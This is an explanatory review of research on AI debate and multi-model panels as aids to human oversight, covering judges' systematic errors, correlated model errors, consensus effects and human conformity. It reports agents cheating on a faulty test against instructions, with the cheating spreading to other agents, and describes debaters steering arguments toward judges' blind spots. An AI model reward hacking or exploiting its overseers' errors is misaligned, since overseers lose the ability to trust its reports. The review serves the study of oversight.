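For *p* = 0.586, the average for people who had read a debate, this gives 0.63, close to the observed 62.5%. But by the same formula, a group is less accurate than its members whenever *p* is below one half. People with a false general belief were right about 44% of the time after a debate, so three of them voting independently would be right about 41% of the time. Groups in which most members had started with a false general belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for groups in which most had started with a true one.

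Groups of two to four people who discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator became more confident but no more accurate. In another experiment, 105 people who had already read one exchange between AIs each joined a written discussion with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people, while average confidence rose from 71% to 76%. On this evidence, an organisation with several auditors should collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

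### AI judges in the same study

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. Five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of the other three did not change measurably. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, so it was responding largely to the order of the arguments.

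The researchers gave AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions. After these judges read a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which was not a statistically significant change, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to compare with those for people because the researchers also told the models to ignore their general knowledge and judge only from the assigned belief and the debate. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following instructions.

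The researchers also formed panels of AI judges who each started with a true or false belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it. In panels where two of the three started with the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The overall drop amounts to 19 of 386 panels, and part of it comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted the roughly 16 panels that never reached agreement as wrong. When the copies could keep their own answers, accuracy barely changed (50.5% to 50.0%).

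Panels that mixed models from several companies did better than panels of identical copies. With seven members, accuracy rose during discussion from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels and fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in the identical ones. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time in identical panels and 11.1% in mixed panels, and they gave up a wrong answer 8.6% of the time in identical panels and 27.8% in mixed panels. The mixed panels also had members with different invented demographic profiles, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models caused the better results. Increasing panels from three members to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy in any format.

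### When a debater can aim for the judge's mistakes

The debaters in the technology study did not know what their readers believed. A more capable AI might infer those beliefs and exploit them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable whenever judges make systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards points that judges tend to get wrong.

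A judge's systematic errors are much more dangerous than occasional slips. Suppose a debate could come down to any one of 100 narrower questions, and the judge answers 99% of them correctly. If the errors are random, a debater with a false case will win about one debate in 100, whichever question decides it. But if the judge always gets the same question wrong, and the debater knows which one, the debater can try to steer every debate to it, so the judge's high average accuracy offers little protection. This matters for the original theory of debate, which relies on the judge to settle the last step correctly.

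A year earlier, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal, took up this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, *ε*, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate he proposes, Alice tries to prove a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also change the human's answers however he likes, on up to a share *ε* of questions. With perfect play, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. Her argument will fail if it depends on a single human judgment that Bob can replace, so she has a better chance with one that rests on many separate judgments.

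It is hard to say which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions on which they are wrong far more often. Irving acknowledges that a low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to make a debate safe. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure *ε* when the true answers are unknown. Dai also worried that all the judgments relevant to one narrow statement might be such a small share of all questions that Bob could replace every one of them, leaving Alice unable to prove something true. Irving replied that giving experts more time can sometimes reveal people's errors. Otherwise, developers might have to raise *ε* until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little, which would base the choice on usefulness rather than safety.

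Voudouris proposes a more familiar partial remedy, a jury of several people judging the same debate. It works if the jurors make different mistakes, because a debater who exploits one juror's blind spot will lose the votes of the others. If the jurors share a bias, however, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely. This would happen if each juror were right 70% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on those that touch the shared bias.

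| Chance of a right verdict | One juror | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most questions | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Questions touching the shared bias | 30% | 22% | 13% |

If the bias affects only a tenth of the questions, the larger jury will do better overall on a test of ordinary questions. But a debater who can steer the argument to that tenth would rather face seven jurors than one. Auditors who trained in the same profession or work for the same company may well share such a bias, and a unanimous vote among them would not reveal it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI and call for research from the cognitive and social sciences.

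Neither study with human judges tested this kind of steering. The voting groups in the technology study show how a shared false belief affects a jury, but the debaters in that study had fixed positions and no information about the readers. In the nearest test, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play the human judges from their study, with the same backgrounds and views on COVID-19. These AI judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters had been told about the judge's views and 77.3% when they had not, so the information did not visibly reduce accuracy. But both debaters received it, and neither had been trained to exploit it.

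## How much does agreement between models tell an auditor?

AI models can all agree and still be wrong. An auditor reading a deliberation transcript will often find that every model reached the same conclusion, and Perplexity advises its users that they can move faster when this happens. Whether that is good advice depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. The studies below measured this by checking models' answers against known ones. They didn't involve human auditors, so they show how much an auditor could learn from agreement but not how people actually react to it.

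### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that explains why several opinions can be better than one. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each voter has the same chance of choosing the right one, greater than one half. It also assumes that voters err independently, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and in very large groups it is almost certain to be right.

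An example with three advisers, each right 80% of the time, shows how much independence matters. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. The share of unanimous answers that are right is therefore

0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%.

Now suppose that one question in ten triggers a misconception that all three share, so they all give the same wrong answer. To be right 80% of the time overall, each adviser must be right on 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 88.9% of the other questions, where errors are still independent. All three are then right on 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2% of all questions. They are all wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%, almost entirely because of the misconception. The share of unanimous answers that are right falls to

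0.632 ÷ (0.632 + 0.101) = 86.2%.

| Three advisers, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Split, majority right | 38.4% | 23.7% |
| Split, majority wrong | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| Split votes in which the majority is right | 80.0% | 88.9% |

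Testing the advisers one at a time would not reveal the misconception, since each is still 80% accurate. The majority's accuracy falls only from 89.6% to 86.9%. But the advisers now agree on 73% of questions instead of 52%, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The majority answer in a split vote is now slightly more reliable than a unanimous answer, because the advisers split only when the question did not trigger the misconception.

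An auditor who accepts unanimous answers and checks only split ones would check 92% of the panel's wrong answers if the models' errors were independent, but only 23% with the shared misconception.

Adding advisers doesn't solve this. Nine advisers of this kind would all be right on 31.2% of questions and all be wrong on 10.0%, so a unanimous answer would be right only 75.7% of the time, less often than a single adviser. This is because at least one of the nine will usually make an independent slip that breaks up a correct consensus, while the shared misconception never causes disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, link shared errors to earlier work on this "paradox of unanimity", in which the possibility of a systematic failure makes overwhelming agreement less reassuring.

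Independence is hard to achieve even among human voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a different theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The panel with the misconception behaves this way, since its majority's accuracy approaches 90% as the panel grows but can never exceed it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, also argue that independence and competence are in tension. The panel shows one form of this tension. If we consider the two types of question separately, errors are independent within each type, but every adviser is always wrong on the misconception questions, so Condorcet's requirement that *p* exceed one half fails there.

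### Disagreement in a good panel

Some disagreement is normal even when Condorcet's conditions hold. The three independent advisers in the example disagree on 48% of questions, so an auditor who treated every disagreement as a sign of failure would distrust a good panel about half the time.

Sasahara and colleagues work out how this changes with the size of the panel. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two advisers support each answer, which requires at least four advisers. For *K* independent advisers with accuracy *p* and error rate *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of visible dissent is

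1 − *q*^(*K*−1) × (*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1) × (*Kq* + *p*).

The first subtracted term is the chance that all the advisers, or all but one, support the wrong answer, and the second is the chance that they support the right one. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is visibly divided on about 61% of questions.

As a panel grows, the chance of a right majority and the chance of visible dissent both approach 100%. If advisers are at least 80% accurate, a right majority is always more likely than visible dissent. Below 80%, visible dissent becomes more likely once the panel is large enough, which takes 14 advisers if they are 70% accurate and 6 if they are 60% accurate. Current products usually consult three or four models, so the 80% boundary matters less to their users than knowing that a divided panel can still have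 a reliable majority.

It is still reasonable to trust the majority less when the vote is close. For 14 advisers who are 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

Too little disagreement can also be a warning sign of shared errors. In the worked example, the shared misconception reduced the proportion of split votes from 48% to 27%. An organisation that keeps the votes of past panels could compare how often they split with the rate expected from independent advisers. Easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy also affect the number of splits, so Sasahara and colleagues advise adjusting for both before treating a shortfall as evidence of shared errors.

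### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42% across 349 models, compared with 13% at random.

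Part of this excess may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would lead even unrelated advisers to the same error. But the agreement is just as misleading to an auditor, whatever its cause.

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Pairs from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and other shared characteristics. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

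Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this with a score:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent, so a score of zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. The researchers did not establish why, but harder questions explained little of the trend. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain whether today's best models are even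 more alike.

Correlated errors reduce the number of opinions a panel really provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this number for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent votes is

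*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with a similar correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent voters of the same accuracy. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the models' shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the annotators.

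Agreement was still informative in this test. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those, while the majority was right on only about 63% of the rest, so 29 of the panel's 280 wrong answers were unanimous. An auditor who checked only the split votes would have examined about 90% of the errors, a much better result than in the example with the misconception, but would have had to check 68% of the items.

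The reliability of unanimous answers varies greatly by subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answer questions separately. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects).

| Question set | Panel's answer right, all questions | Right when unanimous | All four gave the same wrong answer |
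|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% of questions |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% of questions |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% of questions |

On the mathematics problems, unanimous answers were almost always right, probably because independent slips in a calculation rarely lead to the same wrong number. On the science questions, unanimity doubled the chance that an answer was right, but almost one unanimous answer in four was still wrong. That estimate is rough because the panel agreed on only about 26 of the 198 science questions. The panel's overall accuracy was also surprisingly low for four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25%. Liu found that some shared errors came from a common convention, such as all four models giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

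Very large panels of models are less likely than small ones to agree unanimously on a wrong answer, provided their wrong answers vary. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. They all chose the same wrong answer on one of those, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. An auditor with a panel of three has much less protection, since only three models need to make the same error for the panel to be unanimously wrong.

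### One model agreeing with itself

Some panels consist of several copies of one model, and users often ask the same chatbot again to see whether it repeats its answer. Agreement in either case shows that the model's answer is stable. It is weaker evidence of truth than agreement between different models, because a systematic error in the model will affect every copy.

Repeated samples can satisfy Condorcet's independence condition and still produce a wrong majority. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if a fixed model answers the same question repeatedly under the same settings, each answer is an independent draw. But the majority's reliability then depends on the model's accuracy on that question. If that accuracy is below one half on a two-option question, more samples make the majority more likely to be wrong, as with jurors who share a bias.

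*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each participant's set of 50 answers to a question counted as one entry. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the three models, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA entries, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of consistency in 62% of entries and was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was therefore more consistent than the smaller model but not more accurate.

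These error rates shouldn't be applied to current models, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and was not prompted to reason step by step. When GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to do so, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong. Some of the consistency also came from the order of the options, because the models avoided option D even after Ding shuffled the answers. A few of the official answers may have been wrong too.

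More accurate models make fewer consistent errors, but asking again may not reveal those that remain. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions from an official law school admission test. They made few errors and repeated them in all five answers, so a majority vote had little to correct.

Using different models reduces the problem somewhat. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Ding ran a small check comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict.

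### What discussion does to agreement

Models that answer separately can make independent mistakes. Once a model has read the others' answers, it may change its own because one of them contains a good argument or simply because they differ from it. In either case, its final answer is no longer independent of theirs.

Suppose the three independent advisers from the worked example discuss every question, and the one in the minority always gives in. The panel's accuracy stays at 89.6%, the same as with a majority vote, but the share of questions on which all three agree on a wrong answer rises from 0.8% to 10.4%. Since every answer is now unanimous, agreement no longer helps the auditor tell right answers from wrong ones.

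Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a milder version of this in real models. They tested three small open models separately. Three copies of the same model answered each question and then discussed it for three rounds. For comparison, three copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's.

Discussion raised accuracy over the initial majority vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. Discussion also raised the share of questions on which all three copies of a model gave the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with having each copy reconsider alone. Panels that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

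Longer discussions left the copies with almost no independence. After twelve rounds, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions that had initially divided them, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone. These models have about 8 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the size of the effect may differ in panels of commercial models.

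An auditor can partly correct for this if the transcript includes the models' opening answers, which a synthesis that reports only the final consensus leaves out. When a panel starts split two to one and ends unanimous, the auditor should treat the result more like a two-to-one vote unless the argument that changed the third model's answer holds up when checked. For the independent advisers, this would mean being 80% confident in the answer instead of 98.5%.

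Larger teams also tend to converge on an answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* by Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), teams of ten copies of small models discussed difficult mathematics and science questions. Individual models adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and agreement within a team reached 90.1%. Discussion was no more accurate than having each copy review its own answer, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. Some teams also discarded correct answers that a member had produced.

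The confidence that models state is a separate measure from their agreement, and it may be just as unhelpful to an auditor. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* by Ji (2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 played a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judged whether a text supported a claim. After they had read each other's arguments, their stated confidence correlated at only 0.10 with being right, but at 0.69 with their confidence before the discussion. Judgments with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, while those with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time. An auditor who used these ratings to decide what to check would often check the wrong judgments.

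Models can also copy a bad method from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 94% cheated when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test instead.

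These agents were writing code, not debating an answer, so the percentages don't measure how often errors spread in a deliberation. The experiment still matters for auditors because models in a deliberation also work from a shared record, the transcript they are writing. If several models use the same shortcut, the later ones may have copied it from the first.

### When a panel improves the answer

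Some of the same research shows that panels can be useful under the right conditions, with the strongest results coming from different models answering separately. On 30 competition problems, Liu found that a vote among four models was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 answers from one of them. The four-model vote worked because the models' right answers necessarily matched and their wrong answers tended to differ.

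A panel's vote can be less accurate than its best model. In Kohli's test, the nine-model panel scored 72.0% on one set of sentences, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, but on another set the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. Liu found that voting does not beat the strongest model when the models' abilities are very unequal. But an organisation may not know in advance which model is best for its questions, and a panel gives it some protection against choosing a poor one.

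Evidence that discussion itself helps is weaker. Ji's three-role panel was 8.5 points more accurate than a single model on one set of claims and 4.4 points less accurate on another. But the single model was the smaller GPT-5 mini, so the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with a difference between models. On the set with the largest gain, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate than a single reasoning model used in place of GPT-5 mini.

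A comparison within the panel is better evidence that discussion helps. On claims from Wikipedia, accuracy was 83.6% when the agents could read the earlier round and 78.8% when they could not. Reading it may have helped them notice details in the shared evidence that they had missed the first time. But their second-round arguments usually added little new content, and because they all had the same sources, discussion could not give them any new documents.

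Discussion may also be more useful with a mix of models, as it seemed to be for the AI judges in experiments by Carro and colleagues.

Clear objections can also limit the spread of errors. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 12 cheated, and after a second warning only 2 did. The warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, so an objection may need to come before the panel has settled on an answer.

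## How do people respond when a panel of AI advisers agrees or splits?

An auditor who knows that AI models share mistakes may still find it hard to contradict three of them at once. Researchers have tested how people, rather than AI judges, react when AI advisers agree or disagree. The participants mostly saw short, separate pieces of advice, which are more like a set of parallel answers than a record of models debating each other.

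### One, three or five advisers

The most direct test is in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). In its experiments, 348 online workers each made 50 predictions on a single task. Some used a short profile to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each case, they gave an answer, read the AI advice, and then gave a final answer.

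In the main study, 260 people received advice from one, three or five advisers. Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. On the recidivism task, panel size made no measurable difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference on the dating task was close to significant (*p* = 0.064). The study therefore gives no reason to prefer five advisers to three, but it doesn't establish that five are worse.

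People's improvement with three advisers could have come from following more accurate advice rather than from judging advice better. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. The real majority was probably less accurate than that because all the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases. Panel size had no measurable effect on how often people switched to a right majority or kept their own right answer against a wrong one.

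These advisers were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, so they were much simpler than the models in a deliberation transcript. GPT-4o only put their reasons into words. No adviser received or responded to another's advice. Each explanation named the three features that had mattered most, such as age or education, which gave readers little to check. An auditor who can open a source or redo a calculation may depend less on counting votes.

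### When all three advisers agree

Tsuchiya and Baba then compared cases in which the three advisers agreed with cases in which they split two to one. The table also includes figures for people who had only one adviser. A right answer counts as kept if the person stuck with it when the adviser or majority was wrong. A wrong answer counts as corrected if the person gave it up when the adviser or majority was right.

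| | One adviser | Three advisers, split | Three advisers, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept, income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Right answers kept, recidivism | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Right answers kept, dating | 56% | 65% | 32% |
| Wrong answers corrected, income | 59% | 46% | 90% |
| Wrong answers corrected, recidivism | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| Wrong answers corrected, dating | 42% | 37% | 59% |

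When the panel was unanimous and wrong, people whose first answer was right usually gave it up. This matters for auditing because they would have caught these errors by trusting their first answer. People kept only slightly more of their right answers against a split panel than against a single adviser, and far fewer against a unanimous panel. This suggests that unanimity did more harm than a split did good, although the comparison with a single adviser involves different people and cases.

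Unanimity also helped people, who corrected many more of their mistakes when the panel was unanimous and right. But they showed little ability to tell when a unanimous panel was right and when it was wrong. On the dating task, people contradicted by a unanimous panel gave up 68% of their right answers and 59% of their wrong ones. On recidivism, they gave up 58% and 54%, and on income 79% and 90%. These figures are averages of rates that varied widely from person to person, so the small gaps between right and wrong answers could be due to chance. The increase in switching when the panel was unanimous is much clearer.

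Whether this helps overall depends on how often a unanimous panel is right when it contradicts the reader. Suppose a unanimous panel contradicts readers 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases. If readers respond as they did to unanimous panels on the dating task, they will correct about 18 more wrong answers than if they respond as they did to split panels, but they will also abandon about 7 more right ones. That is worthwhile unless abandoning a right answer is more than 2.7 times as harmful as failing to correct a wrong one. If the panel is right in only 60 of the 100 cases, both numbers are about 13.

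When a competent reader disagrees with a panel, the panel is less likely to be right than its overall accuracy suggests, because the reader's disagreement is evidence that it is wrong. Perplexity's advice to move faster when models agree doesn't account for this. A reader who had already reached a different answer would have good reason to slow down.

People also became more confident after unanimous advice, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and slightly less confident after a split. The ratings combine cases where the panel was right and cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether people became as confident when it was wrong.

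### One dissenter and a near-even split

With five advisers, the panel could be unanimous, have one dissenter or split three to two.

| | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept, income | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Right answers kept, recidivism | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Right answers kept, dating | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| Wrong answers corrected, income | 99% | 80% | 31% |
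| Wrong answers corrected, recidivism | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Wrong answers corrected, dating | 63% | 43% | 24% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even one dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform. People followed the majority less often when one adviser disagreed, at least on the recidivism and dating tasks. There is weaker evidence that a dissenter helped people keep right answers. None of the differences between unanimous and four-to-one panels in how often people kept a right answer was statistically significant, and on recidivism people kept right answers less often when there was a dissenter. On that task, when people's first answer differed from the majority's, their final answer was right 67% of the time with a unanimous panel and 37% with a single dissenter. The dissenter seems mainly to have made people less willing to accept correct advice.

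Advice improved accuracy on all three tasks after a four-to-one split but did not measurably improve it on any task after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion and too much information. A simple calculation gives their explanation some support. If advisers are independent and each 70% accurate, a majority that leads by one vote is right 70% of the time, whether the split is two-to-one or three-to-two. Yet people improved on all three tasks after two-to-one splits, so the advice in a three-to-two split may have been just as informative but harder to use.

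Another possibility is that the three-to-two cases were harder. The advisers had learned from the same data, so a near-even split may have meant that the profile contained little useful information. People's confidence fell after these splits on the income and recidivism tasks, which would be reasonable under either explanation.

### Second opinions without reasons

Auditors usually see an AI's conclusion before they have formed their own. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied this situation in three preregistered experiments, with the planned measures and analyses published in advance. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with an AI recommendation visible from the start. The AI was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw a second opinion, which gave a verdict but no reasons.

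In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from other online workers. The researchers chose workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds of second opinion made people accept fewer wrong recommendations but also reject more correct ones. With the workers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Overall accuracy did not measurably change.

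Right recommendations were three times as common as wrong ones, so the smaller effect led to more mistakes than the larger one prevented. At those rates, people would catch about 3 more errors per 100 reviews but reject about 5 more right answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time, they would catch about 1 more error and reject between 5 and 6 more right answers. At that accuracy, a second opinion like this could be worth having in a safety review only if accepting a wrong conclusion were nearly five times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

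The published agreement rates imply that the three groups of workers who gave second opinions were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time. Overreliance on the AI fell most with the last group, which did worse than chance. Disagreement from such an inaccurate group was a poor guide to when the AI was wrong, so people were probably becoming more suspicious of the AI in general rather than better at spotting its mistakes.

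Disagreement lowered people's reliance on the AI, but agreement did not raise it. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of unanimity found by Tsuchiya and Baba, but differences between the experiments could explain it. One worker's verdict without reasons is weaker support than two more AI advisers who give reasons, and participants who had seen the AI's recommendation first may already have been close to accepting it.

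In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the same second opinions as coming from either a worker or another AI. The label made no measurable difference overall. In the condition most like a typical panel, the second opinion was labeled as another AI's and usually agreed with the first AI. This did not significantly reduce overreliance, and it made people less accurate than having no second opinion.

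The third experiment let 336 people decide when to see a second opinion. Only about a third of those offered one asked for it. The 31 people who asked at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, accepted 47% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option. They didn't reject significantly more of its right recommendations. This result is promising, but the group was small and self-selected. People were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%). Overall, people offered the choice did not accept significantly fewer wrong recommendations, and they rejected more right ones.

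### A second model that disagrees

A transcript usually gives the dissenting model's reasons as well as its verdict. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested a simple form of this on 178 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI gave a verdict on each of 20 reviews and was wrong on eight. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw the words that had influenced it. A third group saw those words, followed by a second model's opposite verdict and the words that had influenced that verdict. For comparison, a fourth group saw words for and against the verdict, all from the first model.

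People accepted fewer wrong verdicts when a second model disagreed than when they saw a single explanation, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. The second model's dissent also reduced this overreliance more than the first model's own evidence for and against did (*p* = 0.009). This suggests that people take an objection more seriously when it comes with a different verdict from another model, so asking one model to list the weaknesses of its own answer may not have the same effect.

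But the dissent may have worked by cancelling the first model's influence. The researchers measured agreement with the AI on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw one explanation and 0.115 in a separate group who judged the reviews without AI advice. People who saw the dissent scored close to the unaided group. They reported less trust in the AI, and some said they had gone with their own judgment.

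Unaided people were right 61% of the time and the AI 60%, so participants lost no accuracy by ignoring the AI, though they probably would have if it had been more accurate. The models also disagreed on every review, so participants could not learn when disagreement was a useful warning and when they could ignore it.

### Evidence or social pressure?

People can follow a group because they treat its view as evidence about what is true (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in or avoid disapproval (normative conformity). Both can operate in human groups. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants went along with a group's unanimous and obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question in 37% of trials on average.

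The two kinds of conformity probably need different remedies. Telling an auditor that three models share the same blind spots could weaken informational conformity, because agreement among such models is weaker evidence. It would do less for an auditor who conforms because they feel awkward about being the only one to disagree.

The results from Tsuchiya and Baba fit informational conformity (following others because they seem likely to be right) better than normative conformity (following others to fit in), though not decisively. People rated the pressure they felt from the advisers at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, whatever the size of the panel. They followed the panel most on the income task, where they also rated the AI as most intelligent. Some wrote that a repeated view seemed more likely to be correct, and a few described deliberately counting votes. But others said they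 felt they had to go along with the majority.

The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI was more intelligent, switched to the AI's answer more often. Across the three tasks and three panel sizes, 3 of 18 correlations were statistically significant, two involving intelligence and one involving pressure. Chance alone would produce about one, so this is weak evidence that people conformed for either reason.

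Another experiment gave 88 people three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. If people followed the majority mainly because of social pressure, they should have done so more often with these advisers. On average, they did not, and their accuracy did not change either. However, one participant described the third adviser, William, as "a bit pushy", and on the income task people who felt more pressure switched their answers more often.

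The best evidence for normative conformity comes from questions that have no agreed right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the person's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. They had names and cartoon faces, and introduced themselves before the discussion. The researchers gave every group the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed.

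People who talked with three AI agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents produced no further shift. When the agents agreed with the person, people who heard from five became more extreme in their views than those who heard from three. People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, and some described wanting to belong to the group. On one of the two topics, however, the number of agents made no measurable difference to how far opinions moved.

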